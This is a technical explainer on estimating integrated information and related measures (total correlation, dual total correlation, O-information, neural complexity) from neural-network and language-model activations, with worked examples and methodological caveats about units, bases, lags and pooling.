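# Estimating Integrated Information from the Activations of Neural Networks

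## What integrated information is and what network activations can supply

Integrated information measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. It comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004 and has since revised with colleagues. The quantity is written Φ (phi) and depends on how the system's components causally affect one another. Researchers can calculate Φ exactly only for systems of up to about a dozen components. Modern neural networks have at least many thousands, so researchers compute other measures from recorded network activity and hope that these track Φ or at least capture what was interesting about it.

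To estimate integrated information, an analyst runs a network on a few thousand inputs and saves its activations, the numbers that its components output, in a table with one row per sample and one column per unit. A unit is whatever the analyst treats as a single part. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), the units are attention heads (components of a language model that move information between positions in a text) or, for a DeepSeek model, experts (sub-networks that the model switches on selectively). Each step of text generation counts as one time step. The prompts range from correcting a sentence's grammar to imagining humans who live underwater.

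An integration measure is any number that an analyst computes from such a table to show how far the network as a whole exceeds its parts. There are many of these measures, and nearly all start from entropy.

### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before it is observed. If the variable takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, which is 0.69 nats using natural logarithms or 1 bit using base 2.

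Activations are real numbers, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits, so the definition gives them infinite entropy. The usual substitute is differential entropy, h = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, which uses a probability density in place of the probabilities. A density can exceed 1, so h can be negative, and h changes when the variable is rescaled. Neither property is much of a problem, because the useful measures are differences between entropies, and these stay well defined for continuous variables, as Barrett and Seth (2011) point out in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*.

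Mutual information is one such difference, h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y). It measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Total correlation extends the idea to any number of units. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero exactly when the units are independent.

If the activations follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair, settles all of this:

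h(X) = ½ log det(2πeΣ)

I(X;Y) = ½ log [det Σ_X · det Σ_Y / det Σ_XY]

Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of two sets of units, and Σ_XY is the covariance matrix of both sets together. Total correlation has the same form and equals ½ log(∏ᵢ σᵢ² / det Σ), where σᵢ² is the variance of unit i and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the units. The determinant grows with the volume of the cloud of samples. Correlation flattens this cloud, and the log ratio measures by how much.

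Two units with variances 4 and 1 and covariance 1.6 have a correlation of 0.8. The joint determinant is 4 × 1 − 1.6² = 1.44, so the mutual information is ½ log(4/1.44), or 0.51 nats (0.74 bits). Adding the two units' entropies and subtracting their joint entropy gives the same result, 2.11 + 1.42 − 3.02 = 0.51. With only two units, this is also the total correlation. Dividing every activation of the first unit by 100 lowers its entropy from 2.11 to −2.49 nats and lowers the joint entropy by the same amount, so the mutual information is unchanged.

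However, shuffling the rows of the table doesn't change total correlation, so it doesn't measure how one state leads to another. Time-delayed mutual information captures this better by taking X as the system's state at one step and Y as its state some steps later. It is closer to the measure IIT requires, but still quite different from it.

### How IIT 4.0 defines φ and Φ

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presents the current version of the theory. The theory starts from properties that it takes every experience to have, such as being specific and being a single whole, and turns each into a requirement on the causal powers of a physical system. The calculation needs units that have a finite number of states and update in discrete steps. An experimenter sets the system to each possible state in turn and records the probability of each next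 state in a table called the transition probability matrix. This matrix describes what the system would do from any state, including states it never visits on its own.

Next comes the current state, s. For each possible next state s̄, the theory's intrinsic information is

p(s̄|s) · log₂ [p(s̄|s) / p(s̄)]

where p(s̄) is the average probability of reaching s̄ when all starting states are equally likely. The s̄ with the largest value is the system's effect state. A mirror-image calculation, again with all prior states equally likely, picks out a cause state.

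A partition divides the units into two or more parts and replaces some of the signals between them with random noise, so each part loses its inputs, its outputs or both. The loss on the effect side is p(s′|s) · log₂ [p(s′|s) / p_cut(s′|s)], where s′ is the effect state and p_cut is its probability after the cut. The cause side has a similar formula, and the partition's loss is the smaller of the two. The minimum partition is the one with the smallest loss after dividing by the number of connections it could sever. The system integrated information, φ, is the loss across that partition before this division. If any partition leaves the cause or the effect state just as probable as before, φ is zero. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022, preprint) explicitly states that φ is therefore zero for a purely feed-forward network, in which signals never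 return.

As an example, suppose two binary units each copy the other's last state, correctly with probability r ≥ 1/2. Both copies are correct with probability r². This probability falls to r/2 if noise replaces one connection, and to 1/4 if it replaces both. The loss per severed connection is r² log₂(2r) in both cases. IIT breaks the tie by choosing the cut with the larger total loss, so φ = 2r² log₂(2r). This is 2 for perfect copying (r = 1), 1.37 for r = 0.9, and 0 for chance-level copying (r = 1/2).

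IIT then requires two more searches. The first compares overlapping sets of units, and only the set with the highest φ counts as a candidate for consciousness. The second compares grains, which define whether a unit is a neuron or a group of neurons and whether a time step is a millisecond or a second. The analyst must try every grain and keep the one that maximises φ.

Φ is a different quantity from φ and is calculated last. Each subset of the winning set gets its own φ value for the causes and effects it specifies (a "distinction"), as does each overlap between distinctions (a "relation"). Φ is the sum of all these values. The two quantities can differ greatly. In the preprint's examples, a ring of six units, each copying its neighbour, has a φ of 1.74 and a Φ of only 7.65, while a six-unit lattice with richer cross-connections reaches a Φ of 6,747.

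The definition of φ is still changing. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system with only one possible next state has no alternatives, and so makes no difference to itself. They cap φ at a new quantity that can be no larger than −log₂ p(s′|s). For the copying pair, this lowers φ from 1.37 to 0.30 at r = 0.9, and from 2 to 0 at r = 1. This is awkward for artificial networks, whose units mostly compute a fixed function of their inputs, although Mayner and colleagues say that coarser grains or a fluctuating background can supply the missing randomness. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) documents that PyPhi, the standard software for these calculations, now has separate 2023 and 2026 settings, so a published φ means little without the setting used to compute it.

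### Why nobody computes it for a large network

Every step above multiplies the amount of computation. A system of n binary units has 2ⁿ states, and the transition matrix has a row and a column for each. There are 2ⁿ − 1 sets of units to compare. The number of partitions grows even faster. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with 150 distinct directed cuts for four units and 1,061 for five, and the same counting rule gives about 40 million for ten. These counts are all for a single grain.

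*PyPhi* (2017), written for the previous version of the theory, reports a running time on the order of n · 53ⁿ for n units and a practical limit of 10 to 12 units. Calculations for rings of three, five and seven simple gates took about 1 second, 16 seconds and 2.75 hours, the last on 32 processor cores. Gaussian formulas make the loss across any one cut quick to compute, but *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) notes that the number of cuts still grows exponentially with the number of units.

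Besides size, another obstacle is choosing which values to give the activations. An experimenter can set any activation in an artificial network to any value, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but IIT requires all states to be equally likely. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, observe that no such distribution exists for a continuous variable without hard bounds. Activations on a chip do have a finite number of possible values, at most 65,536 for a 16-bit number. However, four such units already have 2⁶⁴ joint states, and making them equally likely would give a distribution that depends on the number format, whose values are concentrated around zero.

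A table of observed activations cannot replace the interventions. If the perfect copying pair starts with both units on, they stay on forever. The table then contains only ones, so its entropy and every measure based on entropy are zero, yet φ by the 2023 formula is 2. Observed activations can also lead us to overestimate integration. Two units that both take input from a third will be correlated even if neither affects the other, but the φ of that pair is zero.

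Unrecorded units make φ even harder to estimate. He et al. studied noisy four-unit networks with one unit unrecorded and found that mechanisms whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits produce identical one-step recordings of the other three units, so more data of this kind would not distinguish them. By their figures, the largest φ any four-unit system can have is 1.21 bits.

*Computing Integrated Information* (Krohn and Ostwald, 2016) reformulates the previous version of IIT so that every step follows from a joint probability distribution over two adjacent time steps. This requires no intervention, which the paper avoids partly because perturbing a continuous system would mean visiting infinitely many states. The distribution still assumes maximal uncertainty about the earlier state, so an analyst who has only a table of activations must first fit a model of the transitions.

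### How the measures for data split off from the theory

The measures that do work on a table of activations descend from the idea that IIT grew out of. In 1998, Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that the brain activity behind experience must be both integrated (unified) and differentiated (able to take many distinct forms), because experience is both. They called this combination dynamical complexity. It was a statistical property of activity, and they did not claim that it was enough for consciousness.

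Tononi's 2004 version of Φ measured a system's capacity to integrate information, without accounting for time. Measuring it required repeatedly perturbing arbitrary subsets of the system, which Barrett and Seth judged infeasible outside simulations. The 2008 version, by David Balduzzi and Tononi, accounted for time by measuring how much information a system generates when it enters its current state, beyond what its parts generate on their own, given a uniform prior over earlier states. It applied only to systems with discrete states and no memory beyond the last step.

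In 2011, Barrett and Seth replaced the uniform prior with the distribution of states that the system actually visits. As a result, the measure works for continuous variables, needs no perturbation, and can be computed from covariance matrices when the data are Gaussian. They also added a second version, which compares how well a linear model of the whole system predicts an earlier state with how well models of the parts do. The two versions coincide for Gaussian data.

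They acknowledged that replacing the uniform prior with the observed distribution changes Φ from a measure of what a system could do to a measure of what it did. The result also describes a period of activity with stable statistics, whereas IIT requires a value for one state at one moment. In a later formulation of IIT, Albantakis and colleagues require the uniform distribution and rule out an observed one.

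### Strong and weak IIT

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *The strength of weak integrated information theory*, distinguish two versions of the theory that interpret such a measure differently. Strong IIT claims that consciousness is identical to maximal integrated information in any physical system, and that Φ is its quantity. Weak IIT treats measures of integration as explanatory correlates, which accompany aspects of consciousness and help explain them but are not strictly necessary or sufficient for them. They read the brain experiments cited in favour of IIT as supporting only the weak version.

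*Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches* (2023) argues that the label "weak" is too broad. It distinguishes "aspirational" work, in which researchers aim to test IIT itself and compromise on the measure only because they must. Barrett and colleagues call a stand-in for Φ a proxy, rather than an approximation, when its error has no known bound.

Strong IIT requires Φ, which nobody can compute for artificial networks. Mediano and colleagues limited weak IIT to claims about the brain. A high score for a language model describes the statistics of its activations, and inferring consciousness from it would require an argument that neither version of IIT provides.

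### Redundancy and synergy

"Integrated" is ambiguous even as a purely statistical term. Suppose two friends each have an invitation with the date of a party on it. Either can tell you the date, so their information is redundant, and asking the second adds nothing. Now suppose one friend knows only that the party is three days after Ana's birthday, and the other knows only when Ana's birthday is. You need to ask both to work out the date. Information that is available only from the sources taken together is called synergy.

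The standard binary example of synergy is exclusive-or, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With fair, independent inputs, each input alone carries 0 bits about the output, but the two together carry 1 bit, all of which is synergy, as the truth table in *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) shows.

Most cases mix redundancy and synergy, and ordinary information theory cannot separate the two. Two sources can carry redundant information about a target, information unique to each, and synergistic information, which makes four unknowns. Mutual information gives only three values, one for each source and one for the pair, so one part must be defined separately. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews attempts to supply this definition, usually for redundancy.

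The distinction matters because the word "integration" is used for both, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) objects to this conflation. Total correlation also fails to separate them. Three units that all copy one fair coin have a total correlation of 2 bits, while the two inputs and the output of an exclusive-or have 1 bit. Copying therefore scores twice as high as a computation whose output depends on both inputs together. The Gaussian formula does worse. It returns zero for the exclusive-or, because every pair of variables is uncorrelated and the covariance matrix is the same as for three independent coins.

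## Choosing the units and the time steps

Before applying any formula, an analyst has to decide what the columns and rows of the activation table stand for. IIT requires trying every grain, which is infeasible for a large network, so the analyst has to pick one. That choice alone can move a network's score from zero to well above zero.

### Neurons, latent dimensions, heads or layers

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes one text position at a time. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, a vector that runs through all the layers. The units could be MLP neurons, coordinates of the residual stream, heads, experts or whole layers. In a smaller network, a unit is often a latent dimension, one coordinate of the vector the network computes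 from its current input.

Analysts mostly choose units on practical grounds. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, which form about 8.4 million pairs at every layer, so comparing attention heads takes much less computation. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error in six simulated environments. They wanted units that were few enough to measure, varied enough to be informative, and the same in every environment, so they used the 64 latent dimensions from which the agent computes its action. These criteria are sensible, but none concerns where one causal part ends and another begins. Coarse units also hide whatever happens inside them. For example, a score that compares whole layers will miss an interaction between two groups of neurons in the same layer.

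### Reducing a vector to its length

A neuron outputs one number, but an attention head outputs a vector. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* replaces this vector with its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, because storing one number per head saves memory and makes it feasible to compare every pair of heads.

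Taking the norm of a vector discards its direction. The vectors (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (5, 0) all have length 5, yet a weighted sum in a later layer gives opposite results for the first two. In the extreme case, a head's output could move at a constant speed around a circle centered on the origin. Its current position would predict its next position perfectly, but its norm would never change, so any measure based on the norm's entropy would be zero.

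Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) note in *Measuring Integrated Information* that mutual information does not change under a one-to-one transformation of each variable. The norm is not one-to-one, so using it can lower the mutual information between two sets of units, but cannot raise it. However, most integration measures are differences between several such terms, so a score based on norms can be higher or lower than the score for the full vectors.

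Norms also introduce artefacts. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) excluded the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because in most models the activations there were orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere and inflated the results. Both head studies also take the norm of a head's vector before the output matrix maps it into the residual stream. Multiplying the head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the output matrix can change that norm without changing the model's behaviour. It doesn't change the length of the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

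The choice of component also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues found that the balance between synergy and redundancy shifted gradually towards synergy with depth when they used MLP outputs alone. With the combined output of attention and MLP, they found a much sharper synergistic region in the intermediate-to-late middle layers.

### Rotating the axes changes the parts

The total correlation between coordinates depends on the choice of axes. For example, if two Gaussian latent dimensions, x and y, each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their total correlation is again 0.51 nats. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. Their variances are 1.8 and 0.2, and their covariance is zero, so their total correlation is 0.

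The rotation doesn't change what a following linear layer can compute. If the layer computed 3x + y before the rotation, it can get the same number from 2.83u + 1.41v. Every Gaussian latent space has axes like u and v, its principal components, so an analyst who is free to choose the basis can always reduce total correlation to zero.

Decorrelating the units first doesn't solve the problem for measures that involve time. Suppose u and v both have variance 1 and never affect each other. The correlation between u and its own next value is 0.9, while v is independent noise at every step. The time-delayed mutual information of the pair is −½ log(1 − 0.9²) = 0.83 nats, all of it from u, so the whole equals the sum of its parts. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate is an equal mix of u and v, and its correlation with its own next value is only 0.45, so it carries 0.11 nats about its own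 future. The pair still carries 0.83 nats, so the whole now exceeds the sum of its parts by 0.60 nats, even though the two coordinates are uncorrelated at any one moment in both bases.

Barrett and Seth saw this dependence as a challenge to treating Φ as a physical quantity. They wondered whether the coordinates that maximise Φ might sometimes be a system's natural ones, but left the question open.

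### When a basis is privileged

Axes are better candidates for units if they belong to a privileged basis, meaning one whose axes the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. MLP neurons qualify by construction, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. For example, ReLU sets negative values to zero, so rotating the vector before this step would change the function the network computes. Attention heads qualify as blocks, because each computes its own attention pattern, but the axes inside a head are arbitrary. Experts also qualify as blocks, because the model switches each one on or off separately. A latent vector that passes directly from one linear layer to another has no axes privileged by the architecture.

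The residual stream is a harder case. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes it as acquiring a rotational preference only during training. De Varda and colleagues measured how strong this preference is in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, checked the match on new sentences, and repeated this after randomly rotating the axes. The random rotations lowered the correlation for every pair of models, from 0.27 to 0.25 on average, but a rotation fitted to maximise the match did far better than the models' own axes. In a separate test on pairs of Pythia models, the advantage of the original axes grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. One suspected cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately.

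So the coordinates of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary, but an advantage this small is a weak reason to treat them as the system's parts. A simple check is to compute the integration measure in the network's own basis and again after several random rotations. If the score changes a lot under rotation, the analyst needs to justify the choice of axes.

### What counts as a time step

For an agent, the obvious time step is one step of its environment. Pigozzi and Levin used this with a lag of one step and compared two designs. One includes a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries a hidden state from each step to the next, so the agent's past can affect its present directly. The other is a feed-forward policy with no memory, whose latent vector depends only on the current observation. Successive latent vectors in this policy still share information, because a pendulum's angle changes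 little between steps and depends partly on the agent's last action. All of this information passes through the environment, so the score describes the loop formed by the agent and its environment. The φ of the feed-forward policy alone would be zero.

Transformers have no single recurrent state. To process a token, each head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from all positions so far, and uses the results to weight an average of their value vectors. The model keeps the keys and values in a cache, which grows with every token. The whole cache and the latest token together determine the next step, so analysts who take the previous step's activations as "the past state" use only a small part of what matters. Zhang and colleagues showed that the rest matters by skipping a layer only while the model processed the prompt, which still changed the computation when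 the model later generated its answer. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes.

The cache also limits which units can affect which. A head's output feeds into the keys and values of higher layers, so it can influence those layers at the next step. It can reach its own layer or lower ones at that step only through the token that the model generates and receives as its next input. If the analyst runs the model on a fixed text, this route disappears. The activations of two heads in the same layer can still predict each other's next values because both heads draw on the same context.

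Another option is to treat depth as time, with each layer as a step. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B through 64 half-layers at the last token of 1,000 text samples. This matches the order of causation, since each layer computes from the one before. However, every layer has its own weights, so the transition rule changes from layer to layer. The units also have to persist across layers. Residual coordinates do, and their values in successive half-layers typically correlate above 0.8. Each half-layer only adds an update to the existing vector, so other directions should show similar continuity, although Fernando and Guitchounts found it unexpected in a basis that isn't privileged. Heads don't persist, because the third head of one layer has no special relation to the third head of the next.

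### Choosing the lag

The lag is the number of time steps between the past state and the present one. In Barrett and Seth's simulations, Φ peaked at a lag of one in networks whose next state depended only on the current one, and at a lag of two in a network whose next state depended directly on the last three.

In language models, the activations at the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current activation (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, *Priors in Time*, 2025). Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that the correlation between activations at different positions fades more slowly in deeper layers. If an analyst uses a lag of one for every layer, differences in their scores may therefore partly reflect how slowly the activations change rather than how the units combine. Timescales may also vary within a layer, and *Persistent Sparse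 Autoencoders* (2026) proposes learning a separate timescale for each feature extracted from the activations. Computing the score at several lags at least shows whether the ranking of layers depends on the lag.

### Which samples to pool

An analyst can record activations from one long run, from many short runs, or from many inputs at one fixed step. Using one long run assumes that the distribution of states doesn't change over time (stationarity) and that a single run, if long enough, visits states in the same proportions as many separate runs do (ergodicity). Using many inputs at a fixed step requires neither assumption, but the result applies only to that step and that mix of inputs.

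The activations of language models are not stationary. Lubana and colleagues found that activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, and that the correlation between two positions depends on where they are in the text as well as on the distance between them. They found almost none of this in artificial data built to be stationary. A score computed across a whole response therefore mixes periods with different statistics. So does a score for an agent that starts with a swinging pendulum and ends with a balanced one. Barrett and Seth suggest removing trends, taking differences between successive steps, or using short windows. These remedies can change what the score measures. For example, a score based on differences measures how well changes predict later changes.

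Pooling runs can also make units appear integrated when they are not. Suppose two units both respond to a prompt's topic, a number that stays constant within a prompt and has variance 1 across prompts. At every token, each unit adds independent noise with variance 4. Within one prompt only the noise varies, so every measure is zero. Across many prompts, each unit has a correlation of 0.2 with its own next value and carries 0.020 nats of information about that value. The pair carries 0.059 nats about its next state, because two noisy readings together give a better estimate of the topic. This is 0.018 nats more than the sum for the separate units, although the units never interact.

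The topic of the text is a common input here, and some measures are more vulnerable to common inputs than others. One measure discussed by Langer and Ay (2020) in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration* is stochastic interaction, which adds up the uncertainty about each part's next state given its own past and subtracts the uncertainty about the whole's next state given the whole past. If an outside signal is drawn independently at every step and gives two units a correlation of 0.8, stochastic interaction is 0.51 nats even though the past predicts nothing. Langer and Ay argue that the score should be zero in this case, and it is zero for any non-negative measure that cannot exceed time-delayed mutual information. That limit would not remove the effect of the topic, because the topic persists from one token to the next.

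Langer and Ay also point out that a model can include known inputs as separate variables. This suits artificial networks, whose inputs are all recorded. But if a network has no internal randomness, its full input determines its activations, so holding all of that input constant leaves no variation to measure. A milder remedy is to subtract each sequence's average activation, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did. The sum of the correlations over all lags rose roughly steadily with depth before the subtraction, but levelled off in the second half of the network after it.

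### What to report

Zhang and colleagues document many of these choices. They used 10 questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and state the random seed, the prompt format, the limit of 2,048 new tokens and the rule for choosing each token. For others to reproduce an integration score, a paper needs to state:

- the network, the training checkpoint and the units, including any components left out;
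- the exact point in the computation where the analyst recorded the activations;
- how the analyst reduced vectors to single numbers, if at all;
- the basis, and any rotation, rescaling or selection of principal components;
- what one time step is, and the lag;
- for a transformer, whether it generated text or processed a fixed one, how it chose tokens, and whether prompt positions count;
- the number, source and length of the runs, and where their randomness comes from (prompts, token sampling or an environment's starting conditions);
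- which steps or tokens the analyst dropped;
- whether the analyst pooled the runs before computing the score or averaged separate scores;
- any trends, averages or known inputs that the analyst removed or held constant.

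## Scores from a single layer: covariance, entropy and encoder outputs

The quickest scores to compute need activations from only one layer at one moment. They measure how strongly the units in that layer depend on one another. Most come directly from a covariance matrix, which makes them fast but also easy to overinterpret.

### Total correlation and dual total correlation

For Gaussian activations, total correlation (TC) depends only on the correlation matrix R, which has ones on its diagonal and the correlation of each pair of units everywhere else:

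TC = −½ log det R

It has no upper limit, and Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2024) point out in *SΩI* that it is infinite for continuous units that copy one another exactly. An analyst therefore has to remove duplicate units first. Any unit that never changes also has to be removed, because correlations with a constant unit are undefined.

Dual total correlation (DTC) starts from what each unit keeps to itself. Let h(Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ) be the uncertainty about unit i that remains for someone who knows the values of all the others. Subtracting these private parts from the joint entropy leaves the uncertainty that the units share:

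DTC = h(X) − Σᵢ h(Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ)

The Gaussian version of DTC is ½ log det R + ½ Σᵢ log (R⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of R, (R⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, equals 1/(1 − r²), where r² is the share of unit i's variance that a linear regression on the other units explains. Syntropy, a Python package for these measures, also gives DTC as (n − 1) times the total correlation (TC) of all n units, minus the sum of the TCs found by leaving out one unit at a time.

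With two units, DTC equals TC, but with three they can differ a lot. DTC reverses the order of the two earlier examples. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, gives a DTC of 1 bit for the three copied coins (against a TC of 2) and 2 bits for the exclusive-or (against a TC of 1). Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, interpret TC as the strength of the constraints on the group and DTC as the amount of randomness its members share. The copies satisfy two constraints (the second coin equals the first, and so does the third) but share only one coin's worth of randomness. The exclusive-or satisfies one constraint and has two coins' worth of randomness, none of it private to one unit. If each of n units has m possible values, neither measure can exceed (n − 1) log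 m.

DTC still mixes redundancy with synergy, because it is positive for both systems. It just gives synergy more weight.

### O-information and the meaning of its sign

Since TC is larger for the copies and DTC is larger for the exclusive-or, Rosas and colleagues subtract one from the other. They call the result O-information:

Ω = TC − DTC

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. It is +1 bit for the three copies and −1 bit for the exclusive-or. For n units with m values each, Ω lies between −(n − 2) log m and (n − 2) log m, so it is always zero for a pair. For continuous units it is unbounded.

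For three Gaussian units with correlations ρ₁₂, ρ₁₃ and ρ₂₃, it comes to

Ω = ½ log [det R / ((1 − ρ₁₂²)(1 − ρ₁₃²)(1 − ρ₂₃²))]

If all three correlations are 0.8, Ω is 0.40 nats. If instead the first two units are independent and the third is their sum plus some noise, with a correlation of 0.6 with each, then either input alone carries 0.22 nats about the third unit. The two together carry 0.64 nats, which is 0.19 more than the sum, so Ω is −0.19. Covariances cannot reveal the synergy in an exclusive-or, but they do reveal this milder kind, which appears whenever a unit sums independent inputs.

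Ω is the balance between redundancy and synergy, so a value near zero is hard to interpret: both may be absent, or they may cancel. Rosas and colleagues show that O-information is additive across independent groups. Three copies of one fair coin beside an unrelated exclusive-or therefore score +1 − 1 = 0 bits, the same as six independent coins. Recomputing Ω without one unit shows whether that unit contributes mostly redundancy or mostly synergy, which helps expose such cancellations.

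Zero is also a poor baseline for judging the sign of Ω. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) found that about 63% by volume of all possible correlation matrices for three units give a negative Ω. The imbalance grows quickly with the number of units. When they drew covariance matrices for eight units from a Wishart distribution, a standard model of random covariances, they needed more than a thousand draws to find one with a positive Ω. Their formula gives an average Ω of −4.7 nats for these matrices. The same formula applies to a covariance matrix estimated from only about eight samples of eight independent units, although the true Ω of those units is zero.

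A negative Ω in a network layer is therefore weak evidence that training has organised anything, since a random covariance matrix of the same size would probably give a negative Ω too. A positive Ω is more unusual. Liardi and colleagues prove that Ω is never negative if the dependencies form a tree, in which each variable depends directly on at most one other. Synergy requires at least one variable that depends directly on several others, like the adding unit above. Liardi and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether large real systems are as synergistic as random ones.

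Gaussian formulas introduce an error in the other direction. Liardi and colleagues drew data from mixtures of Gaussians, fitted a single Gaussian to each set, and found that Ω was consistently higher for the fit than for the original, although the fit matched each mean and covariance to within 1% on average. The sum TC + DTC was lower, so the fit had lost synergy rather than gained redundancy. Summarising the data with a few factors raised Ω further, and using fewer factors raised it more. An analyst who compresses a layer before computing Ω may find redundancy that the compression produced. Bounoua and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by training a neural network to estimate Ω.

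### Neural complexity

IIT's own ancestry includes a score of this type. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994), in *A measure for brain complexity*, wanted to capture how the brain combines specialised local areas with global integration. Their neural complexity, which later authors often call TSE complexity after their initials, divides the units into two groups in every possible way and measures the mutual information between the groups:

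TSE = Σₖ ⟨I(Xₖ ; X₋ₖ)⟩, for k from 1 to n/2 (rounded down)

Here Xₖ is a set of k units, X₋ₖ is the set of all the others, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all sets of size k. The score is zero for independent units. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes the characteristic shape of this complexity score as an inverted U, low when all units are independent or all are synchronised, and highest in between.

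Neural complexity does not favor synergy, although that shape suggests it does. Any division of three copied coins into two groups gives a mutual information of 1 bit, as does any division of the exclusive-or, so the two systems have the same neural complexity. Rosas and colleagues found that, across randomly drawn distributions, neural complexity had a correlation above 0.97 with TC + DTC, which measures the total strength of dependence, whatever its kind.

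The inverted U also does not automatically carry over to continuous activations. If every pair of Gaussian units has the same correlation and this correlation approaches 1, the mutual information between any two groups grows without limit, and so does the score. Complexity falls at high correlation only if something, such as noise or a finite number of states, limits how much information the units can share.

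The number of divisions is another obstacle. The 64 latent dimensions in Pigozzi and Levin's agents can be divided in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways. For large systems, Syntropy samples a chosen number of divisions at each size instead of trying them all.

### Effective rank and participation ratio measure spread

Some common descriptions of a layer are easy to mistake for integration measures. The eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix are the variances along its principal components. The participation ratio estimates how many of these components matter:

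PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Effective rank measures the same property using an entropy. It is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is component i's share of the total variance. Some papers use singular values instead of variances, so papers should state which they use. Both scores run from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to n, when it is equal in all directions.

Two units with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 have eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, a participation ratio of 1.22 and an effective rank of 1.38. Two independent units with variances 1.8 and 0.2 have the same scores. As in the earlier example, rotating the axes turns one system into the other, which changes the total correlation but not the spread. A low participation ratio can therefore come from correlated units or from unequal variances. Scaling every unit to variance 1 first rules out unequal variances, but the ratio then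 depends only on the average squared correlation and is highest when the units are uncorrelated.

The entropy of a whole latent vector also measures spread. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) introduces an estimator of this entropy that works for language models with up to 12 billion parameters. The estimate can be used to assess integration only when combined with the entropies of the vector's parts.

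The table below gives the scores for six systems of three units. All values except the participation ratio are in nats, and every Gaussian unit has variance 1 except in the last row.

| System | TC | DTC | Ω | Neural complexity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of a coin | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two coins | 0.69 | 1.39 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 3 |
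| Gaussian, all correlations 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| Gaussian, third unit adds the other two | 0.64 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.49 | 2.03 |
| Gaussian, independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gaussian, independent, variances 4, 1 and 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.62 |

### What the loss of a variational encoder contains

A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a few latent dimensions and reconstructs the input from them. For each input x, its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent dimension. The network draws the latent vector z from the normal distribution with those parameters, written q(z|x), and passes it to the decoder. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q(z|x) and a fixed prior p(z), usually independent standard normals. This divergence is the average of log [q(z|x)/p(z)] over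 draws from q(z|x), and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Since training software logs the KL term anyway, it is tempting to use it as a ready-made integration score. Splitting it up shows why that would be a mistake. Let q(z) be the distribution of latent vectors pooled over all inputs, and let q(zⱼ) be the pooled distribution of latent j alone. Multiplying and dividing by both of these gives

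log [q(z|x)/p(z)] = log [q(z|x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)]

Averaging each part over inputs and draws gives

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first part is the information that the latents carry about the input. The last part adds up how far each latent's pooled distribution is from the prior. Only the middle part, the total correlation, measures how the latents depend on one another, so only it could count as integration, subject to the limits described above.

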